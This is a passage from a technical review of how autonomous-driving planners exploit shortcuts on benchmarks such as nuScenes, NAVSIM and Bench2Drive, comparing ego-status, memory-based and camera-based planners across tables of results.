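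Li and colleagues objected to AD-MLP's use of past positions as an input, because those positions come from a human driver and a planner in control of a vehicle would have only its own. They built Ego-MLP, which uses the vehicle's velocity, acceleration, yaw angle and driving command but no past path. They also generated plans with each competing planner's published code and scored them all with one program, which checked for collisions on a grid of 0.1-metre squares.

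The table gives averages over the three horizons. "Overhead features" means the map-like summary of the surroundings that UniAD and VAD compute from camera images before they plan. The last column is the curb collision rate, which Li and colleagues introduced to measure how often plans cross the edge of the road.

| Planner | Where the ego status enters | L2 error (m) | Collisions (%) | Curb collisions (%) |
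|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | speed only | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP | the only input, with the command | 0.35 | 0.37 | 3.13 |
| UniAD | nowhere | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| UniAD | overhead features | 0.66 | 0.62 | 1.72 |
| UniAD | overhead features and planner | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD | nowhere | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| VAD | overhead features | 0.72 | 0.54 | 2.72 |
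| VAD | overhead features and planner | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| BEV-Planner | nowhere | 0.55 | 0.59 | 4.26 |
| BEV-Planner++ | overhead features and planner | 0.35 | 0.34 | 3.16 |

(For Ego-MLP's curb collisions the paper prints an average of 2.93%, but its figures for the three horizons average 3.13%.)

Removing the past path increased the error only slightly. Ego-MLP's error of 0.35 metres is lower than UniAD's and about the same as VAD's, even when those planners have the ego status. Driving straight on at the current speed, which requires no training, gives an error of 0.83 metres, lower than UniAD's or VAD's without ego status.

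Li and colleagues built BEV-Planner, a camera-based network, and BEV-Planner++, which adds ego status. BEV-Planner++ has the same L2 error as Ego-MLP, so adding six cameras to the ego status did not reduce this error. Training also converged much faster with ego status. In their example scenes, the overhead features of BEV-Planner were most active ahead of the vehicle, while those of BEV-Planner++ were most active close around it and often behind it. Li and colleagues suspect that BEV-Planner++ learned almost nothing useful from its images. That would fit gradient starvation, in which learning an easy cue keeps a network from learning a harder one, though a few pictures of network activity are weak evidence for it.

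The table also shows that ego status can reach a planner indirectly. UniAD and VAD compute their overhead features with BEVFormer, a network that mixes the ego status into its starting values. Ego status hardly affects BEVFormer's object detection score, which is 41.6 with it and 41.3 without. But when Li and colleagues removed it from BEVFormer, the planning error rose from 0.66 to 1.03 metres for UniAD and from 0.72 to 1.25 for VAD. Many comparisons between planners "with" and "without" ego status had overlooked this indirect input. Because ego status can dominate nuScenes scores, *MOVER* reports as its main result the version whose planning module receives none. However, data from the vehicle's internal network still feed into that version's overhead features.

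### Blank images and false speeds

Ego-MLP's score doesn't show how VAD uses its own cameras, so Li and colleagues took the trained VAD network, with ego status in its planner, and corrupted one input at a time without retraining.

| Change to VAD's input | L2 error (m) | Collisions (%) | Curb collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| Simulated rain on all images | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.89 |
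| All images blank | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 |
| Speed halved | 3.19 | 1.71 | 2.83 |
| Speed raised by half | 3.20 | 3.08 | 7.01 |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 | 7.98 | 1.23 |

With blank images, VAD detected no objects or lane markings, but its L2 error rose by only 0.09 metres. Rain, snow, fog and glare all had about the same effect on L2 error, and each gave a slightly lower collision rate than clean images did. Setting the speed to zero raised the error to more than sixteen times its normal value. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) repeated the speed test and found an increase of over 800%.

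The errors suggest that the length of VAD's planned path is nearly proportional to the speed it receives, whatever the cameras show. When that speed is set to zero, the errors match those of a vehicle that plans to stand still while the human drives on at about five metres per second. Halving the speed or raising it by half produces about half that error.

This result alone doesn't prove that VAD learned a shortcut. Any planner needs its current speed, and even a careful rule-based planner would plan badly with a broken speedometer. VAD's training data also never included a zero speed paired with images from a moving vehicle. Ideally, a safe planner would detect this contradiction, but VAD wasn't trained to do so.

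The blank images are stronger evidence because the plans changed so little. As a control, Li and colleagues also blanked the images for a VAD network trained without ego status, and its error rose from 1.25 to 4.33 metres. The same design can therefore rely heavily on cameras when it has no easier input. Some of the increase probably came from losing information about the vehicle's speed rather than about the road, since the network had only the driving command left.

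Even when VAD had ego status, blanking the images raised its collision rate by about two thirds and its curb collision rate by half.

### Plans that leave the road

Neither L2 error nor the usual collision rate penalises a plan specifically for running off the road, so Li and colleagues added the curb collision rate. They draw the road boundaries on a grid of 0.1-metre squares and count the plans that touch them. Some marked boundaries are harmless to cross, and the human drivers sometimes cross them, so the measure is useful for comparing planners but not for judging a single plan.

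By this measure, going straight on at the current speed is far worse than any of the trained planners in the first table, and Ego-MLP does worse than UniAD and VAD with ego status. UniAD's optional final step also does badly. It adjusts the finished plan to keep clear of other road users but ignores the road's edges, and the curb collision rate rises from 1.72% to 7.83%, almost as high as for going straight on. Reporting only the collision rate, which falls from 0.62% to 0.51%, would make this step look like an improvement in safety.

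The new measure also has a serious flaw, which Li and colleagues acknowledge. A plan that barely moves scores well because it can't leave the road. VAD with its speed set to zero has a curb collision rate of 1.23%, the lowest in either table, but its plans are on average six metres from the human's path and collide with other road users in 8% of cases.

The curb collision rate also doesn't reliably show whether a planner is looking at the road. BEV-Planner receives images of the road, yet it crosses the road's edge more often than Ego-MLP, which receives none. BEV-Planner learns only to match the human's path, while UniAD and VAD also learn to recognise road boundaries as a separate training task.

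Averages can hide changes here too. When Li and colleagues blanked the images of the VAD network without ego status, its curb collision rate stayed at 3.8%. Under a command to turn, however, the rate nearly doubled, from 9.1% to 17.6%, while under a command to go straight it fell from 3.1% to 1.7%, because the blinded network made cautious plans straight ahead. (The column labels in the paper's table give these the other way round, but only this reading agrees with the text and reproduces the overall rate when 87% of the samples go straight.)

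### When learning the map makes the score worse

If looking at the road matters mainly in turns, a planner that does it better could score worse on average. Li and colleagues tested this by training a version of BEV-Planner without ego status to recognise lane markings and road boundaries as well as to plan.

| | Without map training | With map training |
|---|---|---|
| L2 error, all samples | 0.55 m | 0.96 m |
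| L2 error, command to go straight | 0.51 m | 0.97 m |
| L2 error, command to turn | 0.81 m | 0.89 m |
| Collisions, all samples | 0.59% | 0.89% |
| Collisions, command to go straight | 0.40% | 0.91% |
| Collisions, command to turn | 2.25% | 0.78% |
| Curb collisions, all samples | 4.26% | 2.60% |

Map training cut collisions in turns by about two thirds and made the planner leave the road less often. But collisions on straight roads more than doubled, and because straight roads make up 87% of the samples, the overall collision rate rose by half. Anyone choosing between the two planners by L2 error and overall collision rate would have rejected the one that collided less in turns.

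The paper gives an average error of 0.48 metres for straight driving without map training, which is probably a mistake. The errors at the three horizons are 0.27, 0.47 and 0.78 metres, which average 0.51. Using 0.51 also gives the printed overall error, since 0.87 × 0.51 + 0.13 × 0.81 is 0.55. The collision rates fit less well, because the same weighted sum for the planner without map training gives 0.64% instead of the printed 0.59%.

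The map-trained planner started from weights already trained to recognise maps, and those weights might have caused its losses. To check, Li and colleagues trained ordinary BEV-Planner from the same weights. It improved slightly, to 0.52 metres and 0.42% collisions, so the extra training task caused the losses. The researchers suggest that lane information adds little on a straight road and may even interfere. Another possibility is that the fairly small network lacked the capacity for both tasks, in which case a larger one might have gained in turns without losing so much elsewhere.

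The result for turns depends on few events. At the three-second horizon, the collision rate in turns fell from 4.84% to 2.05%, or from a little over 30 colliding plans to about 14. Those plans come from even fewer separate turns. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (2025) used its own criterion to select the turning samples from the nuScenes validation set, and the resulting 680 samples come from only 17 scenes. A single difficult junction could account for a good part of the change. These counts don't affect the finding that an average over mostly straight driving can hide what happens in turns, but the claim that map training makes turns safer needs a larger test.

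### A nearly blind planner on nuPlan

nuScenes is small, and its plans cover only three seconds. nuPlan has far more driving and asks for plans of eight seconds, over which extrapolation should work less well. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, tested there what a planner needs to know. Their PDM-Open is a simple network that receives the vehicle's own motion and the centre line of the lane it should follow. It has no information about other road users.

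They compared it with their own rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, and with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), an older rule for keeping distance from the vehicle ahead. Scores range from 0 to 100. In the closed-loop test, the simulated traffic reacts to the planner.

| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | 38 | 77 |

PDM-Open is last in the closed-loop column, though it is far ahead in the open-loop column. Karnchanachari and colleagues found a similar reversal in their nuPlan tests, but UrbanDriver, the open-loop winner there, received information about the surrounding traffic. PDM-Open shows that a planner can get a high open-loop score on nuPlan without any information about other vehicles.

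A planner does need to know where the lane goes. Without the centre line, a network given the vehicle's current state scored 69 in open loop and 51 in closed loop. When Dauner and colleagues added the vehicle's past motion, the open-loop score rose to 72 and the closed-loop score fell to 38. Dequan Wang and colleagues' planners in Grand Theft Auto V also did better in open loop and worse in closed loop when given past positions. Adding past motion changes only one input, so its effect is better evidence of copycat behaviour than the contrast between PDM-Open and PDM-Closed, which differ in almost everything. Dauner and colleagues also warn against reading AD-MLP's result too broadly, because removing all information about the scene does harm over eight seconds even in open loop.

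Good driving can also score badly in open loop for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that open-loop measures often penalise valid alternatives to what the human did. A planner that drives one metre per second slower than the human is eight metres off after eight seconds, even if the slower speed is just as safe. PDM-Closed's score of 42 may reflect many such harmless differences. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that earlier studies found no reliable correlation between plain distance errors and closed-loop driving scores.

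### Is the planner at fault, or the test?

One reply is that ego status is a proper input, because every plan has to start from the vehicle's actual speed and removing that information would not make a planner safer. Li and colleagues make the same point and state that they don't oppose using ego status. On this view, nuScenes was too easy, and the remedy is a harder test.

*DriveE2E* (2025) introduces a benchmark that recreates real traffic in a simulator and covers a broader range of driving behaviour than nuScenes. Of the five planners tested on it, AD-MLP, which has no view of the road, had the highest L2 error in open loop and drove worst in closed loop, successfully completing 1% of its routes. Open-loop tests may therefore still be informative when the scenes are varied enough. However, five planners are too few to establish how closely open-loop and closed-loop scores agree, and it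 is easier to identify a planner that has no view of the road than to rank several that do.

The reply is right about speed, but the ego status in a recording also includes the human driver's response to the road, much like the brake light on the dashboard. If the driver sees a red light and starts to brake, the recorder stores a falling speed and a negative acceleration, and a planner that extrapolates them will predict a stop without having seen the red light. When the planner is driving, no human brakes for it. Li and colleagues' objection to the recorded past path therefore also applies, to a lesser degree, to their own Ego-MLP. Harder scenes don't remove this advantage, because a recording of a difficult junction also contains the start of the human's response to it.

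AD-MLP, Ego-MLP and PDM-Open show that a planner can get a high open-loop score on nuScenes or nuPlan without looking at the traffic, so a high score doesn't prove that a planner looks. These results are evidence about the benchmarks and don't show how any other planner earned its score. VAD without ego status, for example, depended heavily on its cameras on the same benchmark where Ego-MLP scored so well.

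Blanking the images gives evidence about one trained network, regardless of how well camera-free planners score, and a network can pass or fail the test on any benchmark. But how informative the result is depends on the measure and the scenes. VAD's L2 error rose by an average of 0.09 metres over samples of which 87% have a command to go straight. If the images mattered only in turns, the error there would have risen by about 0.7 metres, which is a large effect. Li and colleagues don't give separate figures for straight driving and turns in this test, so VAD could have ignored its cameras on straight roads and used them at junctions.

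## Do newer benchmarks still reward shortcuts?

After AD-MLP and similar planners did well on nuScenes without any input showing the road, benchmark designers changed the test scenes and the scoring. A planner that only continues the car's current motion scores badly on the newer benchmarks, but a planner can still score well on NAVSIM with little response to traffic.

### Harder scenes and a score for outcomes

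NAVSIM's filter drops every scene that a constant speed and heading would handle well, which leaves about 103,000 samples for training and 12,000 for testing. A simulated controller drives a simple model of the vehicle along the planner's four-second trajectory, while other road users follow their recorded paths. The distance to the human's path doesn't enter the score, which has the name PDMS (Predictive Driver Model Score):

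PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

Each part lies between 0 and 1:

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the vehicle causes a collision with a road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object. Being hit from behind doesn't count.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the vehicle leaves the road.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what the rule-based planner PDM-Closed could safely cover.
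- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the vehicle ever comes so close to another that holding its speed and heading would soon cause a crash.
- C (comfort) compares acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, with fixed limits.

Colliding with a road user or leaving the road therefore reduces a scene's score to zero, while caution lowers it much less. A safe, comfortable plan that covers half the possible distance scores (2.5 + 5 + 2)/12, or 79%. A vehicle that never moves despite a clear road ahead can still score 7/12, or 58%.

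In *NAVSIM*'s test results, a small network given only the ego status scored 65.6 out of 100, far more than holding speed and heading constant did, but every planner with sensors scored above 83. On nuScenes, by contrast, Ego-MLP matched planners with six cameras. TransFuser, which uses cameras and lidar, lost only 1.5 to 2.6 points when *NAVSIM* retrained it without its speed and acceleration as inputs.

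NAVSIM also compared its score, PDMS, with closed-loop driving results for 151 planners in the nuPlan simulator. For all five types of planner, PDMS correlated better with the closed-loop results than nuPlan's distance-based score did. The paper warns, however, that a high PDMS doesn't guarantee good closed-loop driving, because nothing reacts to the planner in PDMS tests and its errors have no time to build up.

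### Synthetic views and staged events

The second version of NAVSIM addresses part of this weakness. *SV-WAM* (2026) explains that it adds synthetic camera images to approximate what a planner might see after leaving the expert's path. The planner first plans from the real images, then from several synthetic ones. According to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), the benchmark gives the most weight to synthetic views near the endpoint of the first plan, then multiplies the weighted score by the first-stage score. A planner that scores 70% in both stages therefore gets 49% overall, which is why good planners score in the forties.

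Each stage uses an extended formula, which *SparseDriveV2* (2026), a planner paper, writes out in slightly different notation:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

DDC penalises driving in the wrong direction, and TLC penalises running red lights. LK measures lane keeping, while HC and EC measure comfort. The program does not penalise any fault that the human driver also committed. The surrounding traffic now follows simple rules for keeping its distance instead of replaying the recording.

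*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which introduced the method, reports a strong correlation with closed-loop simulation. It lists some limits: the synthetic views take one to two hours of computing per scene, some visual errors may remain, and the simulated traffic is simple. The planner also never has to continue from its own mistake, because the benchmark's designers chose the second stage's starting points in advance.

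*Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a fully closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes, each built around a single event, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping out. The driving score is the percentage of a route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction and averaged over routes. The success rate is the share of routes completed in time with no infractions.

Short routes make the driving score steadier. Each red light a planner runs multiplies its score by 0.7, so on a long route a planner that covers 90% of the distance would score 90 if it ran none, 63 if it ran one and 44 if it ran two. Jia and colleagues also balanced the training clips across scenario types and weather. They suggest that their planners were still poor at merging, overtaking and emergency braking partly because so few frames in each clip involve the event itself.

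The Waymo end-to-end dataset (WOD-E2E, 2025) concentrates on rare, difficult situations in real driving, which directly addresses their scarcity. But a planner can still get through a rare hazard by copying the vehicle's recent motion if the recorded vehicle is already braking when the planner takes over.

### Driving from memory

A camera image shows both the permanent layout of a place and what is happening there now. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) tests how much of a benchmark score depends on the layout alone by replacing a planner's camera input with stored features from other drives past the same spot.

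Löwens and colleagues started from DrivoR, a strong camera-based planner. Its vision network condenses the images into 64 vectors. One part of the planner then proposes trajectories, and another scores them and picks the best. The researchers ran the vision network over the training recordings and stored the resulting vectors as memories, each with the vehicle's position and heading. At test time, their planner, MemoryDrivoR, receives no images. It looks up as many as ten memories recorded within 20 metres of the vehicle, at most one from each earlier drive, along with their positions relative to it. A small network compresses each memory to eight vectors. The researchers trained this network and retrained the planner to work with its output.

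Most memories on NAVSIM come from drives several weeks before or after the test scene, so they can't show the current traffic or the colour of a traffic light. They can show the road, the crossings and perhaps how crowded the place usually is. The compression also removes some of the stored vectors' information about vehicles and pedestrians on those days.

The researchers ran the same comparison on several benchmarks. RealEngine and HUGSIM are simulators that render realistic images from recorded scenes and let the planner drive in a closed loop. The last column of the table shows the gain from memories divided by the gain from cameras, with both gains measured relative to the planner that uses only ego status.

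| Test | Ego status only | With memories | With cameras | Share of the camera gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 | 72.9 | 91.1 | 93.7 | 88% |
| NAVSIM v2 | 28.3 | 45.0 | 46.7 | 91% |
| RealEngine, open loop | 65.6 | 87.1 | 86.6 | 102% |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 55.1 | 72.3 | 88.2 | 52% |
| RealEngine, inserted vehicles | 39.2 | 28.1 | 53.8 | negative |
| RealEngine, two copies of the planner | 51.9 | 43.4 | 63.9 | negative |
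| HUGSIM | 29.1 | 32.2 | 36.4 | 42% |
| Bench2Drive, driving score | 11.6 | 34.7 | 61.0 | 47% |
| Bench2Drive, success rate (%) | 2.4 | 9.5 | 30.5 | 25% |

On NAVSIM v1, MemoryDrivoR outscores many planners that use cameras, including UniAD, which scores 83.4. Most of its loss relative to DrivoR was in progress, which fell from 90.0 to 86.0 because it generally drove more slowly, especially where traffic is often dense. The collision term fell only from 99.0 to 98.3, but that means the planner lost about 70% more points to collisions without cameras than with them (1.7 rather than 1.0).

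The planner did slightly worse with a detailed road map than with memories. With the map in place of the cameras, it scored 86.6 on NAVSIM v1 and 40.8 on v2. The memories may contain information about the usual traffic at a place that the map lacks. They also come from the vision network DrivoR was originally trained with, which could give them an advantage over a newly added map encoder.

MemoryDrivoR doesn't need many memories or very precise positions. It scored 89.8 on NAVSIM v1 with a single memory per scene, and 86.9 with position errors typical of consumer equipment.

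A camera-based planner might also do well by memorising the test locations, since the training and test drives overlap geographically. Löwens and colleagues checked this by retraining the ordinary DrivoR without any data from Pittsburgh and testing it only there. It scored 42.7 on NAVSIM v2, compared with 39.0 when the training data included Pittsburgh. On Bench2Drive, leaving two towns out of training and testing in them changed the driving score from 61.0 to 61.2 and the success rate from 24.1% to 27.7%. Memorised locations therefore don't explain DrivoR's scores. The test doesn't show whether DrivoR responds to traffic, because a planner can see the layout of an unfamiliar street through its cameras.

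In the Pittsburgh result, removing a fifth of the training data raised a NAVSIM v2 score by 3.7 points. Smaller differences on that benchmark may therefore be partly chance, including the 1.7-point gap between memories and cameras.

### What the first moment gives away

A planner that can't see a traffic light should do badly at red lights. On the 98 NAVSIM v2 scenes with a red light on the route, MemoryDrivoR scored 49.9 and DrivoR 50.3. Löwens and colleagues examined scenes in which MemoryDrivoR stopped at a red light or before a crossing. In most of them, the human driver had already begun to brake when the planner took over.

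Suppose a car is travelling at 8 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared. At that rate, it stops after four seconds and 8²/(2 × 2) = 16 metres, whereas at constant speed it would cover 32 metres in that time. The initial speed and acceleration therefore distinguish stopping from driving on. If a stored memory shows a stop line 16 metres ahead, continuing to brake is reasonable whatever the light looks like, and the planned trajectory ends before the light has to change back.

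Relying on the car's initial motion is the same kind of shortcut as relying on the dashboard brake light, and NAVSIM's selection of harder scenes doesn't remove it. The initial motion becomes less useful over a longer drive, because a planner can't use it to predict when a light will turn green or whether a cyclist will appear 20 seconds later. NAVSIM v2 adds four seconds to the test, but each of its synthetic scenes starts with a new speed that suits the situation, which restores part of the cue.

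Every Bench2Drive scenario begins with the vehicle at a standstill, whether the right action is to wait or to go. The planner therefore cannot use the initial speed to predict the coming manoeuvre. After that, the vehicle's speed results from the planner's own driving.

RealEngine provides a test of this explanation on 14 NAVSIM scenes. In open loop, where the planner plans once from the recorded motion, MemoryDrivoR scored 87.1 and DrivoR 86.6. In closed loop, over an equally short period, the recorded motion is available only at the first step. MemoryDrivoR's score fell to 72.3, while DrivoR's rose to 88.2. Losing the cue may explain MemoryDrivoR's drop, but drifting into unfamiliar positions in closed loop could also have lowered its score, and 14 scenes are very few.

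### Scenario mix, closed loop or route length?

Despite its low error on nuScenes, AD-MLP did not complete a single Bench2Drive route without an infraction. Jia and colleagues first reported a driving score of 9.14 for it, and the Bench2Drive leaderboard now lists 18.05. It also did poorly in open loop, where its average L2 error over two seconds was 3.64 metres, compared with 0.73 for UniAD and 0.91 for VAD. Jia and colleagues attribute this to more varied behaviour in their data, which contain more turns than nuScenes. Closed-loop feedback and route length can't have caused the open-loop error, because the planner wasn't driving in that test.

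The scenario mix probably isn't the whole explanation either, because the error is too large. If the expert accelerates, brakes or corners at a steady rate a, a planner that extrapolates its present velocity is off by ½at² after t seconds, or 0.94a on average over the four half-second points. For the average error to reach 3.64 metres, the expert would have to brake or corner hard in a typical sample, at about 3.9 metres per second squared. AD-MLP receives the vehicle's motion and should have been able to learn at least this extrapolation. Missing readings may have contributed to the error. CARLA sometimes returned no speed or motion reading, and the researchers entered zeros instead, which would hurt a planner that has no other information. They don't report how often this happened.

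The memory experiments are better evidence about what stops a shortcut from working. Harder scenes help, since ego status alone is no longer enough on NAVSIM. But on the same filtered scenes, memories nearly made up for the missing cameras. Closed-loop driving made a large difference on RealEngine without any increase in length.

Longer runs alone seem less effective at exposing shortcuts. HUGSIM runs last up to 56 seconds, yet MemoryDrivoR came within 4.2 points of DrivoR. Löwens and colleagues suggest that the test is too easy, because its 87 scenarios come from 12 mostly straight routes. But cameras added only 7.3 points over ego status on HUGSIM, and memories recovered 42% of that gain, about the same share as on Bench2Drive. A small gap can therefore also mean that DrivoR makes poor use of its cameras in the simulator. DrivoR was trained on NAVSIM, and with cameras it scored 18.0 on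 HUGSIM's medium scenarios and 41.1 on the extreme ones, which should be harder.

*Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) describes HUGSIM's score as route completion weighted by safety and comfort at each step. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) write in *Comfortably Stuck* that those step scores still measure the planned trajectory instead of the path the vehicle actually drove.

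On Bench2Drive, length does appear to matter, since the gap between MemoryDrivoR and DrivoR in the share of routes without a collision widened the farther they drove. The type of event matters too. On routes with pedestrians and cyclists, the driving score was 64.5 with cameras and 28.2 with memories, compared with 54.6 and 43.2 for merging and lane changes. MemoryDrivoR completed all five routes on which a car enters a highway from a ramp, by slowing down before the ramp every time. Its successful routes averaged about 110 metres in 79 seconds, which is walking pace.

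RealEngine tests most directly whether planners react to other road users. In 21 safety tests, the simulator adds road users that were not in the recording, so a planner that relies on the layout and the vehicle's speed may drive on when it should brake. These tests are deliberate counterexamples to driving from memory. MemoryDrivoR scored 28.1, below the 36.3 of a planner that keeps a constant speed and heading.

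A benchmark can expose a planner that extrapolates its own motion just by changing the mix of scenarios. To expose a planner that has memorized the road, it needs closed-loop driving with events that the planner can't predict from its location. Bench2Drive has all of these features, so its result doesn't show how much each one contributes.

### How far the memory result reaches

Löwens and colleagues tested only one base planner, DrivoR, and their Bench2Drive version of it is weak. It completed 30.5% of routes with cameras, while SimLingo, another camera-based planner in their comparison, completed 66.8%. A stronger camera planner would probably have benefited more from seeing the traffic, but it might also have made better use of memories.

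Part of MemoryDrivoR's drop from NAVSIM to Bench2Drive could come from differences between its two versions rather than from the need to see traffic. On NAVSIM, the planner receives velocity, acceleration and a command, but on Bench2Drive it receives only speed and a command. Repeated drives past the same place are rarer in Bench2Drive's standard training set, so the researchers built the memory bank from a training set ten times larger. The planner still often selected trajectories that kept the car parked, so they made it select by progress alone, which raised its driving score from 26.6 to 34.7.

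The method requires several drives past the same place and good position data, so it can't be used on WOD-E2E, which doesn't provide positions. NAVSIM doesn't officially provide absolute positions either, so Löwens and colleagues had to add them, and competitors on its leaderboard could not simply have copied the approach. The result shows that a planner can score above 90 on NAVSIM v1 without seeing the current traffic, but it doesn't show that camera-based planners with similar scores ignore that traffic.

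### Following the route at a constant speed

A planner that doesn't perceive its surroundings can also score respectably on Bench2Drive. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested one that drives at a constant 5 metres per second and steers towards the next point on the route. On a common subset of ten routes, it scored 48.57, compared with 53.42 for UniAD and 52.37 for VAD. It completed two of the ten routes successfully, while UniAD and VAD completed three each. AD-MLP's failure therefore doesn't prove that a planner needs perception to score well on Bench2Drive.

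Part of the reason is the benchmark's default controller, which turns a planned trajectory into steering. The controller sometimes ignores the trajectory and steers towards the route point instead, and in some scenarios it did so in more than half of all frames. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched off this override, VAD's score barely changed, at 52.49. UniAD's score fell to 19.76 and it completed no routes, so much of its apparent skill on those routes had come from the controller.

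They found a second problem in the route points. In training, the point given to UniAD was typically about 5 metres ahead, but in the test it was about 65 metres ahead. When the points were spaced as in training, with the controller's override still off, UniAD's score recovered to 26.06 and VAD's rose to 59.32. Ten routes are too few to rank planners whose scores differ by a few points, but UniAD's score had fallen by much more than that.

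Bench2Drive's separate comfort score rewards vehicles for standing still. It divides each drive into one-second pieces and counts the comfortable ones, so a vehicle that gets stuck keeps adding comfortable seconds. Across eight planners on all 220 routes, the correlation between comfort score and time spent standing still was 0.97. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected several errors in the calculation and measured comfort by distance driven instead of time, which reduced the correlation to 0.06.

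## What goes wrong when such a planner controls the vehicle?

Getting stuck is among the oldest known failures of planners trained by imitation, yet Bench2Drive's comfort score rewards a vehicle for standing still. Such planners also cut corners when turning, swerve for obstacles in another lane and pull out into oncoming traffic. Researchers using the CARLA simulator have traced several of these failures to particular cues in the training data.

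### Vehicles that stop and never restart

Suppose an expert waits 20 seconds at a red light while a recorder stores ten frames per second. The recording gains about 200 frames of a stationary vehicle that stays stationary, and only a few of it moving off. Low speed therefore predicts "no throttle" very well, whatever the colour of the light. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) identified this correlation as the source of the inertia problem.

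The CILRS planner receives one camera image, the vehicle's speed and a driving command. Its developers trained versions on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by a rule-based expert in a single simulated town, then tested them on NoCrash, their own closed-loop benchmark. A drive succeeds if the vehicle reaches its goal in time without a significant collision. They counted a failure as inertia if the vehicle had stood still without throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out.

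The share of drives that failed this way rose with the amount of training data, and in most tests the planners trained on 10 hours of data had the highest success rate. The table compares them with planners trained on 100 hours. Timeouts include drives in which the vehicle stopped and never moved again.

| Test conditions | Traffic | Success, 10 h (%) | Success, 100 h (%) | Timeouts, 10 h (%) | Timeouts, 100 h (%) |
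|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | none | 97 | 96 | 1 | 2 |
| Training town and weather | regular | 83 | 87 | 0 | 3 |
| New town, familiar weather | none | 66 | 72 | 13 | 8 |
| New town, familiar weather | regular | 50 | 49 | 12 | 10 |
| New town and new weather | none | 91 | 55 | 4 | 42 |
| New town and new weather | regular | 57 | 43 | 6 | 28 |

The sharp fall appears only where both the town and the weather were new. Codevilla and colleagues attribute it to a lack of diversity, because the extra 90 hours came from the same streets and the same expert and so mainly added examples of the most common behaviour. In the calculation with 600 frames, more recordings of the same kind did not help, but here they made performance worse, at least in unfamiliar surroundings.

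Chance in training could explain some of the differences. Across the paper's twelve training runs, which differed only in their random seed, the variation in success was 4% in empty streets and 38% in dense traffic for networks that started from weights trained on ordinary photographs. The 35-point fall in empty streets is therefore hard to attribute to chance, but small differences in dense traffic mean little. Without those starting weights, 100 hours of data gave the highest success rates, though inertia failures still became more common as the data grew.

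The random seed also affects which fault a planner has. Codevilla and colleagues compared two planners with the same design, trained on the same 10 hours of data. One ran into other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop when nothing threatened it and ran out of time. The data make the shortcut available but don't fully determine how strongly a network relies on it.

In the training town's empty streets, the planner trained on 100 hours of data drove through 27% of red lights, compared with 47% for the planner trained on 10 hours. In the new town and weather, it drove through 78%, compared with 64%, even though it also got stuck far more often. The extra data therefore didn't simply make the planner more cautious. It apparently learned to recognise the lights it was trained on, but much of that skill didn't carry over.

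### Predicting speed from the image

To reduce the inertia problem, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to estimate the vehicle's current speed from the camera image alone. Free space ahead, bends and traffic light colours help with this estimate, so training encourages the image-processing part of the network to represent them. The network still receives the speed reading as an input and learns from the same recordings, but the visual cues become easier for the rest of the network to use. This is a sensible remedy if an easy cue has kept the network from learning harder ones.

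In the training town with familiar weather, the extra task raised success from 72% to 83% in regular traffic and from 28% to 42% in dense traffic. In the new town and weather, it raised success from 66% to 90% in empty streets, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. These figures cover every kind of failure, so they don't show how much of the gain came from better restarts. The task is also only a partial remedy, because the planner that timed out on 42% of its drives after 100 hours of training already included it.

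*Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) used the same eight-second test on a planner trained explicitly to predict whether the vehicle should stop or go. Some inertia failures remained, including at traffic lights. The paper adds that traffic can free a stuck vehicle, because the scene changes when a car ahead moves off, and this can trigger a new response. That fits the lower timeout rate in regular traffic in the table above, although collisions also end some of those drives before time runs out. Planners trained by imitation also commonly collide with other cars, which *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) treats as a separate problem from inertia.

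### Steering towards the next target point

Many later CARLA planners receive target points instead of a driving command. These points mark the route along the middle of the lane and are about 30 metres apart on average. Planners with target points completed surprisingly long routes, even though their training data contained few examples of recovering from a steering error. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) investigates why.

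The versions of TransFuser differed in how they received the route. Some were also trained on images from a second camera, which was shifted and rotated at random, with the correct path back to the lane. Each row averages nine evaluations, three for each of three trained networks.

| Route input and design | Shifted views | Driving score | Route completed (%) | Route deviations per km | Collisions with static objects per km |
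|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving command | no | 32 | 56 | 0.86 | not given |
| Driving command | yes | 35 | 54 | 0.99 | not given |
| Target point | no | 39 | 84 | 0.00 | 1.04 |
| Target point, new decoder | no | 43 | 93 | not given | 0.55 |
| Target point, new decoder | yes | 49 | 90 | not given | 0.10 |

The driving scores of the first three versions are close, given how much they varied between training runs, but the difference in route completion is much clearer. To find the cause of that difference, Jaeger and colleagues forced the vehicle out of its lane, and the planned path bent towards the nearest target point. The expert's path always passes through the target points, so steering towards them fits the recordings well. When the point is near, steering towards it brings the vehicle back to the middle of the lane and removes the accumulated steering error.

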